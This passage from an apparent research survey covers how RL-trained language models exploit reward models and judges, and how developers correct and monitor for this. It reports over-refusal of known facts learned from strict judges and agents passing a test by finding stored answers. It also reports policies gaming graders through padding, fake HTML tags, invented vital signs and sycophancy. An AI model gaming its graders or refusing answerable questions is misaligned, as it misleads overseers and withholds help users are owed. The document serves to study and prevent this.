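The penalty corrects the first ranking but makes the second wrong, because the complete explanation needed its 400 words. No rate gets both rankings right, since the padded definition stays ahead unless the rate is above 0.3, and the complete explanation falls behind at any rate above about 0.27.

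*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed rate with a curve estimated from the reward model's own scores:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat f\big(n(y)\big)$$

Here $\hat f(n)$ is the typical score of answers about $n$ tokens long. The method estimates it with a local regression that gives most weight to answers of similar length. The corrected score is therefore how far an answer's score is above or below the typical score for its length. The method needs no preference labels or retraining. It raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained by DPO on the corrected scores had length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained on the original scores.

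The calibration assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so, like AlpacaEval's length correction, it can also remove credit that longer answers deserve.

FiMi-RM also fits a nonlinear curve and uses it to make the reward model's scores less dependent on length. In its experiments, scores rose with length at first but flattened beyond roughly 100 tokens, so a linear penalty would lower the scores of long answers too much. In all seven reported settings, including best-of-n, DPO and GRPO, the length-controlled win rate rose and the answers got shorter. The reward model's accuracy changed by less than one point.

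### Editing the reward model's final layer

Some corrections change the model's internal representation of an answer before the final layer computes the score. Fein and colleagues compare the representations of long and short answers to the same prompts, take the average difference as a "length direction" and remove it. This may also remove other information that the model represents along that direction.

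Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, extended the approach to several traits at once and made the choice of traits depend on the data. In their reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal representation $h$:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

BiasReducer changes only the weights $w$. It first learns to recognize seven traits, including length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, from ordinary preference pairs and from rewrites that strengthen or weaken one trait. For each trait $a$ it then estimates a direction $C_a$, which shows how the representation tends to change as the trait gets stronger. Leaving out a small constant in the denominator, the edit is

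$$w' = w - \lambda_a \frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\, C_a$$

The fraction measures how strongly the weights point along $C_a$. For example, in two dimensions, if $w = (2, 1)$, $C_a = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda_a = 0.5$, the new weights are $(1, 1)$. The model now responds half as strongly along the trait's direction and as strongly as before along the other. For each trait, BiasReducer uses the strength $\lambda_a$ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a set limit.

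For a new dataset, the method ranks the traits by how closely the scores in that dataset follow them and by how much each edit would change the scores. The full version combines the highest-ranked edits. This step uses answers and scores but no labels. With 200 examples per subset, the method chose the same trait as it did with the full data in 97% of trials.

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested the method on five reward models and three sets of answer pairs designed so that style can mislead a grader. The table gives average accuracy, with a retraining method based on RRM for comparison.

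| Benchmark | Original | RRM-based retraining | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

On Arena-StyleConflict, style had systematically misled the reward models, and the edits brought their accuracy to about chance, which is half the pairs.

They then trained two small policies with GRPO, using either the original or the edited version of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers for quality from 1 to 10 and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

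| Policy | Reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

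The edited reward produced less verbose and less sycophantic answers without lowering quality. RM-Mistral-7B had the largest gains of the five reward models on two of the three benchmarks, so policies trained against the other four might benefit less.

### When a correction passes its check and fails in use

A developer who calibrates scores for length usually checks that the corrected scores no longer correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models and found that this check can mislead. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among answers to the same prompt.

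Only the second number matters for best-of-n or GRPO, and the two can differ. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length within any one prompt but are higher on prompts that happen to need long answers. The fitted curve then slopes upward, and subtracting it penalizes the longer of two equally good answers to the same prompt.

The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. In the table, a win rate above 50% means the corrected reward model chose better answers than the original, according to length-controlled AlpacaEval. The columns headed "direction removed" show the results of Fein and colleagues' method.

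| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute (8B) | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 8B) | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
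| Skywork (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

In three cases, calibration turned a mild preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones. On GSM8K mathematics problems, it had the opposite effect and left all five reward models preferring longer solutions. That could happen if harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores, since the fitted curve would then slope downward. For the Allen Institute's model, the share of chosen solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

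Removing the length direction reduced the correlation for every reward model on AlpacaEval and improved the chosen answers for four of the five. But most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, and length-controlled AlpacaEval doesn't fully remove the effect of length. For one model that Lamparth and colleagues cite, its score ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. The small losses may therefore reflect a change in length rather than a drop in quality.

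### A shorter policy that is wrong more often

A correction that reduces length as intended can still cause harm elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against one of the Skywork reward models, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward per 100 tokens. They did four runs at each of three values of $\lambda$. They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, for which the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

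| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Training without the penalty left calibration error almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the increase. With the penalty, stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

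Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, while reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Removing a hedge would then increase the policy's reward in two ways.

The table only partly fits that explanation. With the strongest penalty, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. A preference for sounding sure doesn't obviously explain why the model got more answers wrong. The researchers didn't directly measure whether the reward model rewarded confidence in these policies' answers, or whether the policies refused more questions. The four runs with the strongest penalty also varied a lot, with a 95% interval of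 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy. All twelve runs used the same reward model, dataset and starting policy.

Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a length penalty in PPO on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining hacking took the form of overcautious refusals. They gave examples of these refusals but didn't count how often the policy refused without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

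### Why correcting one trait moves others

Surface traits of answers are correlated with one another. Lamparth and colleagues measured the correlation between length and sycophancy in 14,375 answers from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and other users had judged that every one of these posters had. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers.

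Other results make that link less certain. When the researchers measured sycophancy with a separate yes-or-no verdict from each model, they found no reliable association with length. In their GRPO runs, the length penalty didn't significantly change how often the model gave up its answer when a user challenged it. They also cite Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), who found that sycophancy and long-windedness rose together, so the direction of the link may depend on the kind of sycophancy.

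The next step is that developers estimate a correction on one set of answers, but the trained policy writes different ones. In a simple model from the paper, each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality. All three follow normal distributions in the reference model's answers, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward model adds them up, although only quality matters:

$$\tilde r = \text{length} + \text{confidence} + \text{quality}$$

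A developer removes length, which leaves confidence plus quality. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a reward of this kind has the same spread as the reference model but a different average. Compared with the policy for the uncorrected reward, the averages change by

$$\Delta\,\text{length} = -\frac{1}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta\,\text{confidence} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta\,\text{quality} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{\beta}$$

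where the covariances are those in the reference model's answers. The uncorrected reward had been pulling other traits along with length, and the correction releases them. If hedged answers tend to be long, for example, rewarding length had been holding confidence down.

The same correction can then have four different outcomes, depending on the reference model. Here $\beta = 1$.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
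|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In a contaminated success, the answers improve overall even though another bias has changed. In an overcorrection, the answers get worse although no other bias has changed, which could happen if the penalty removed useful content.

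In the published version of this example, length and confidence covary positively, so confidence falls when the reward for length disappears. Lamparth and colleagues still classify those cases as contaminated success and substitution, because their definition counts any change in another spurious trait. Some of the outcomes they flag could therefore include an improvement in the second trait.

#### What the impossibility result rules out

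Benchmarks for reward models use a fixed set of answers. In the example, the set is the same in all four cases, and each answer has the same original reward, corrected reward and true quality in every case. Any score calculated from these, even one that uses true quality, is therefore the same whether the correction will succeed or fail. This applies to ranking accuracy, correlations with length and benchmarks such as RewardBench 2. Adding more traits or more fixed answers to the benchmark doesn't help.

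The proof assumes that training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty, and that the benchmark's answers are distributed differently from the reference model's. If the benchmark consisted of the reference model's own answers and the developer knew $\beta$, they could predict the outcome of training by reweighting each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference model rarely writes.

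The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Fixed benchmarks can still be informative on average. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise and found that accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results.

### Testing a correction by optimizing against it

Optimizing policies against the original and corrected rewards can tell the four outcomes apart. Lamparth and colleagues prove this too, though it follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. They recommend the following test:

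1. Start from the same policy and optimize it against each reward, with best-of-n or a short run of PPO or GRPO.
2. Compare the quality of the resulting answers, using a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria.
3. Measure several traits that the correction didn't target. For a length correction, these should include at least confidence and sycophancy.
4. Repeat the comparison with a starting policy from a different model family.
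5. Report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, because a narrower spread makes the same KL penalty stronger.
6. If quality fell, try weaker versions of the correction.

The last step helps identify the cause. If removing half of the length term improves quality but removing all of it lowers quality, the correction was too strong. If removing any amount lowers quality, the term probably contained useful information.

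The test can't detect a shift to a trait that nobody measured. It also needs a quality measure that covers whatever gets worse. In the Llama runs, the damage showed up on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. Tracking more traits makes false alarms more likely, but the researchers don't correct for multiple comparisons because they would rather flag a harmless change than miss a harmful one.

None of the 30 papers in the survey reported enough to establish a clean success. For five of the methods, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them the evidence comes from the best-of-64 tests above. Twelve papers reported better answers from trained or selected policies but didn't track enough other traits. The other thirteen didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's answers.

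R-DPO, one of the five, adds a length penalty to DPO. On a summarization task, it lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% at one setting of $\beta$, while changes at other settings were within the margin of error. CROME, which trains on counterfactual pairs, is unusual among the twelve because its evaluation tracks refusals. The policy trained with CROME refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the one trained with the uncorrected reward.

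#### Which successes hold up

Length balancing lowered quality in two independent experiments, so it fails regardless of how it affects other traits. Post-hoc calibration worked well in its developers' experiments but had mixed results in the later test. He and colleagues evaluated their counterfactual pairs on fixed benchmarks, so the impossibility result applies to them directly.

The methods of Shen and colleagues and Bu and colleagues have stronger support, because both produced policies that gave shorter answers, and judges preferred those answers. FiMi-RM also improved policies under several kinds of optimization. But none of the three studies measured confidence or sycophancy in the policies' answers. If a policy had replaced length with a confident tone, a judge that favours that tone could have rated its answers as better.

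BiasReducer comes closer to passing than these do. Its GRPO experiment compared the original and edited rewards, used starting policies from two model families, and measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy. However, verbosity and sycophancy are among the traits BiasReducer is meant to correct, and the main comparison leaves out stated confidence and factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse in the Llama runs. Testing the same policies on a benchmark such as TriviaQA would show whether they had the same problem.

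## Limiting optimization and checking the grader during training

After a developer has corrected every bias they can find, the grader will still make mistakes. The remaining options are to limit how far the policy can exploit the grader, combine several graders, update the grader as the policy changes, and monitor the training run for problems.

### When a KL penalty helps

The KL penalty is the standard way to limit optimization, but studies disagree about whether it works. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with two reward setups. In the first, a program checked the final answer and its format. In the second, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge replaced the program's correctness check, scoring each response from 1 to 5 with access to the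 correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems, and its last column shows the researchers' alternative to the penalty, described below.

| Policy and grader | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
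| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When trained with the judge and no KL penalty, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Some policies fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented most of the damage. With the program as the grader, there was much less to exploit, and the penalty mainly held the smaller policy back.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that the penalty helped. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO against a reward model. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the training reward but improved the policy's win rate. But Liu and colleagues found that coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't stop policies from hacking their 14-billion-parameter judge.

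These coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the same number is a weaker penalty when the scores are more spread out. The kind of exploit probably matters too, because the penalty restrains traits that the reference model almost never shows, such as invented HTML tags, more than common ones such as length.

A penalty can also do harm when the reference model is worse than the policy that training would otherwise produce. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which used verifiable rewards, the grader accepted some correct answers and some exploits, and training without the penalty made the exploits rarer. A penalty of 0.3 pulled the policy back toward the reference model's mixture of the two, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

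### Stopping early and bounding the reward

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping early had much the same effect as a KL penalty. It saves compute, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the training reward often keeps rising after quality has started to fall. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B on Anthropic's helpfulness data, hacking began after about 1,500 steps, but the training reward didn't collapse until about step 2,600, by which time the policy was losing every comparison with the model it had started from.

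Their remedy, Preference as Reward (PAR), makes very high scores worth little extra. It compares the score of the policy's answer with the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, written by the starting model:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer scores 1.

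| Reward model's score | PAR reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.982 |
| 7 | 0.998 |

Preference As Reward (PAR) subtracts a reference response's score from the reward model's score and passes the difference through a sigmoid. If the reference response scores 1, raising the reward model's score from 1 to 3 adds 0.38 to the policy's reward, while raising it from 5 to 7 adds less than 0.02. Policies tend to reach very high scores by exploiting the reward model, so PAR removes most of the incentive to raise the score further where scores become unreliable.

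After one pass through the training data, Fu and colleagues compared each Gemma2-2B policy with the starting model on length-controlled AlpacaEval, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The policy trained on PAR won 70.8% of comparisons, while the one trained on the raw score won 0.1%. Rescaling the score to lie between its running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, so simply bounding the reward produced much of the benefit. These runs used a KL coefficient of only 0.005, though, and a stronger penalty also reduced the hacking. PAR's advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty is therefore probably much smaller than over the raw score.

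PAR hardly raised the quality of the best checkpoint. It mainly kept quality high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. The reward curve also levelled off while the win rate was still high, so a developer could stop training at the plateau.

PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's second network, which has trouble predicting very large rewards. GRPO has no such network. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which undoes much of PAR's compression. And PAR keeps the ranking of two answers to a prompt when both are compared with the same reference answer, so if the reward model scores a padded explanation above a concise one, the padded one still scores higher under PAR.

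### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularization takes a different approach. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy makes the score drop steeply. Real improvements are more likely to lie on broad peaks, because a good explanation with a few words changed is usually still good. They therefore penalize steepness:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

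Here $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\nabla_\theta J$ is its slope with respect to the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For illustration, suppose the policy has one parameter and can end up near either of two peaks. Close to a peak of height $h$ and curvature $c$, the reward at distance $d$ from the top is $h - cd^2/2$, and the slope has magnitude $cd$. The table uses $d = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$.

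| Peak | Height | Curvature | Reward near the top | Squared slope | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 0.8 | 1 | 0.795 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Exploit | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.70 |

The exploit gets more reward than the real improvement without the penalty, but less with it. The penalty is zero at the exact top of either peak, where the slope is zero, but training moves in noisy steps and rarely stays there.

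To apply the penalty, the trainer computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The trainer then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the real update. On the researchers' hardware, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took about 1% longer.

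In the GSM8K experiment, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all four settings. This is good evidence because a program measured accuracy on the test problems, although the 1.5-billion-parameter results come from single runs. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, and 44.2% with neither. But GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so that test couldn't show whether the policy had exploited that model's biases.

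Ackermann and colleagues also proved a link between flat peaks and accurate rewards, but the proof applies to continuous outputs, not text, and assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar answers. They warn that the method could favour a broad region where the grader is wrong. Length bias may create such a region, since a reward model that gives long answers high scores will usually score slightly shorter ones almost as highly.

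Reference resets are a simpler technique that can have a similar effect. The trainer periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. On a summarization task with a reward model as the gold judge, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening an ordinary KL penalty didn't produce the same gain. But resets need many more training steps, and they made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, which won about 82% of comparisons with or without them.

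### Why several graders can share a mistake

Developers can also average the scores of several graders, in the hope that their errors cancel. How well this works depends on how similar the errors are. If each grader's error has a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $K$ graders has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five graders reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of graders can reduce it below 0.5. If every grader adds half a point for padding, so does the average.

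*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement between graders reveals only the errors they don't share. If they all overrate a padded answer, their agreement makes the score look reliable. The paper summarizes Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as finding that ensembles of reward models often reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate the errors their members shared.

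The members of an ensemble should therefore differ as much as possible. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, each reward model started from a separately pretrained language model. In the other, they all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The separately pretrained models were more diverse and reduced reward hacking more.

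WARM, a method from 2024, averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so scoring an answer takes one call instead of several. Fu and colleagues also tested it, using five reward models that differed in learning rate and random seed. The resulting policy won 60.7% of comparisons, far more than a policy trained on a single reward model's raw score but fewer than one trained with PAR. All five reward models were trained on the same preference data, so averaging couldn't remove a bias they had all learned from it.

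#### Five judges that rejected the same answers

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show the effect of a shared error. They trained two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges didn't see the correct answers. At their default setting, they accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer every question, so the researchers made the judges stricter.

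The stricter judges tended to reject answers about states that no longer exist. Among 750 training questions, the Llama policy correctly named the capitals of 12 former states, and a strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. On questions that weren't used in training, the trained policy refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it still got 94% of the refused ones right.

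A majority vote of five judges from different developers hardly helped. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers, and the two policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. A KL penalty of 0.2, applied throughout, didn't prevent this either. The policies' overall accuracy and refusal rate looked no different from those of policies trained with equally strict random rejections, so a developer would have noticed the problem only by looking at former states separately.

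Yue and Vance also trained policies on this task without a judge, rewarding each one for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training, and for abstaining when they had disagreed. This matched training with an answer key to within 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the policies refused only about one in ten of the former-state capitals they knew. The method depends on recognizing when two samples give the same answer, so it wouldn't work for essays.

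#### Ignoring answers on which judges disagree

Disagreement between judges can still help with errors they don't share. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical rubrics in a second paper titled *Judging the Judges*, unrelated to the one on padded answers. Training on the average of scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge separately.

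They then ignored any answer on which the two judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. They did this by replacing the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, which gives it an advantage of zero, so GRPO neither reinforces nor suppresses it. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347, slightly above the best single judge.

Their best version also gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain of its rating, and reached 0.364. GPT-4o-mini was one of its two judges and also graded HealthBench, so part of that gain could come from exploiting the grader. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions have known answers, the best ensemble scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference small enough to be only weak evidence that the ensemble is better.

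### Updating the grader with a few expert labels

As training changes the policy, a developer can collect labels on its new answers and retrain the grader, as Christiano and colleagues did with video-game clips. The policy usually gets more training in each round too, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the better grader. Each round requires another batch of labels and another training run.

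In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which answers experts should label if they can label only a few. The obvious choice, a sample from the model before training, may contain few examples of an exploit that becomes common only after training starts to reward it.

Their method, envelope sampling, aims to include any answer that might become common. It considers a range of rewards close to the judge's, because the true reward and the corrected judge's reward are unknown but presumably not far from it. Training on each reward $f$ would produce a policy $\pi_f$. An answer's chance of selection is proportional to the highest probability that any of these policies gives it:

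$$\rho^*(y) = \frac{\max_f \pi_f(y)}{\sum_{y'} \max_f \pi_f(y')}$$

Suppose a question has one correct answer and one wrong answer that the user believes. The trained policy would give the correct answer 95% of the time under one plausible reward and the wrong answer 90% of the time under another. The chance of selecting the correct answer is then 0.95/1.85, or 51%, and the chance of selecting the wrong one is 0.90/1.85, or 49%, even if the starting model almost never gives the wrong answer.

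In practice, nobody has to train all these policies. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a copy of the policy against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample answers from that copy and randomly discard some, keeping a larger share of those that the copy gives less often.
3. Have experts label the remaining answers.
4. Use the labels to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric.
5. Return to the starting model and train it against the corrected judge.

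Discarding in step 2 matters when a judge has several flaws, because the copy will mostly exploit the one that raises its score the most. Without the discarding, experts might see the same exploit many times and miss the others.

#### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored how complete they were. The rubric rewarded recording vital signs, so the judge overrated notes with plausible blood pressures and temperatures that nobody had mentioned.

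GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of the experts. A second model used those labels to revise the judge's rubric. The researchers then trained the policy with DPO against the revised judge. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with eight notes from the starting model.

| Measure | Before training | Labels on the starting model's notes | Labels on envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|
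| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, according to GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Only 1.6% of the starting model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a random sample of eight notes has about a 12% chance of including such a note. The revised rubric was therefore unlikely to address the problem. The original judge rated both policies' notes as more complete. Envelope sampling avoided the harm, but GPT-5.6 Terra rated it barely better than the untrained model. A test with physicians would be more convincing.

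#### Agreeing with a user's mistake

In a second experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user had expressed a wrong belief. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's answer, so the researchers could calculate the effect of training exactly without training the model. It initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user would have raised this to 37.7%.

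After 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the predicted error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to answers that were already correct. After 256 labels on envelope samples, the predicted error rate was 2.1%. Labeling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 from the starting model.

Each label corrected the judge's score for only one answer to one question. In practice, a developer who sees a single example of flattery might fix the judge's instructions for every question, so the difference in the number of labels needed could be much smaller.

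### Noticing exploitation while the policy trains

A gold judge is useful during training as well as in experiments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the training score and a held-out grader's score as a measure of overoptimization. The held-out grader should come from a different model family. The developer should also break its scores down by topic, because an overall average can hide the loss of a category such as former states.

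Tracking answer length takes almost no effort and can reveal a large change. In the medical experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 4% of the model's answers reached 4,000 characters before training, compared with 97% after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The share after training was 43% with GPT-4o-mini and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although all three judges used the same rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, updating only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) produced answers less than half as long and almost the same HealthBench score.

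People can find traits that nobody thought to track by reading the highest-scoring answers from early and late in training side by side. Reading answers can also uncover faults in the software around the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to human ones. One rewrite deleted the entire rubric. The judge's output then contained no scores, so the software silently assigned 3 out of 5 to everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the original judge's scores had been too high, and the system selected the broken instructions as the best. Only a human audit caught the mistake. A training run with a similar default score could reward malformed answers, so developers should log an error when the software can't read a judge's output instead of filling in a score.

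Wahi also recommends including test cases that no honest answer can pass. In one contract analysis test, AI agents passed all 47 cases, including one that mistakenly required them to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, because they had found the expected answers in stored files. Without access to those files, the same system passed 68.1%. Wahi's systems changed prompts rather than a model's parameters, but a policy that passes an impossible case during training would be just as suspicious.

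#### An agent that reads training logs

Wang and colleagues automated some of this work with an LLM agent. The agent can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from a training run, but it isn't told which bias the researchers added to the judge. It compares early and late answers, proposes a trait that the policy may be exploiting, and writes code to measure how common the trait is at different steps. It then narrows down when the trait began to spread.

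They tested the agent on the six runs described earlier in which policies had learned to exploit the added bias.

| Detector | Runs with hacking detected | Average error in estimated onset |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-Plus | 6 of 6 | 20 steps |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-Plus | 6 of 6 | 33 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 steps |
| Fixed monitor that checks each step separately | 3 of 6 | 72 steps, in the runs it detected |

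The log-reading agent's estimate of the onset was off by at most 16 steps in five of the six runs. It was off by 82 steps in the other run, where the habit spread gradually and the onset was hard to define.

The agent examined the runs after they had finished, so it could compare early answers with fully developed hacking. During a live run it would have less evidence and might notice the problem later. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run had only one deliberately added bias, while an ordinary judge may have many.

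### An order for these checks

None of these studies tested the measures together. The order below starts with the checks a team has to prepare before training and leaves the most expensive remedies until there is evidence they are needed. The reading time and the number of held-out answers are example values.

| When | What to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Measure the policy's exposure to known flaws in the judge | A few thousand answers to sample and grade |
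| Before training | Write a few impossible prompts, and log every failure to read a score | A few hours of work |
| Before training | Choose a held-out judge and a fixed set of prompts, sorted by topic | 12,000 judge calls for 1,000 answers at 12 checkpoints |
| Pilot run | Train briefly against the judge, have experts label envelope samples, and correct the judge | One extra training run and expert time |
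| Main run | Add gradient regularization or a KL penalty | About 1% more time for gradient regularization, plus trial runs to choose the strength |
| Main run, if using PPO | Bound the reward with PAR | One reference answer per prompt to generate and score |
| Throughout the main run | Track length, and the held-out judge's scores by topic | Almost nothing beyond the judge calls above |
| Every few hundred steps | Read 50 high-scoring answers, or have an agent search the logs | Under two hours at two minutes per answer, or the agent's model calls |
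| If the held-out score falls | Return to an earlier checkpoint, label recent answers and correct the judge | New labels and a repeat of part of the run |
| If judges make different mistakes | Add a second judge and ignore answers on which they disagree | Twice the grading cost |

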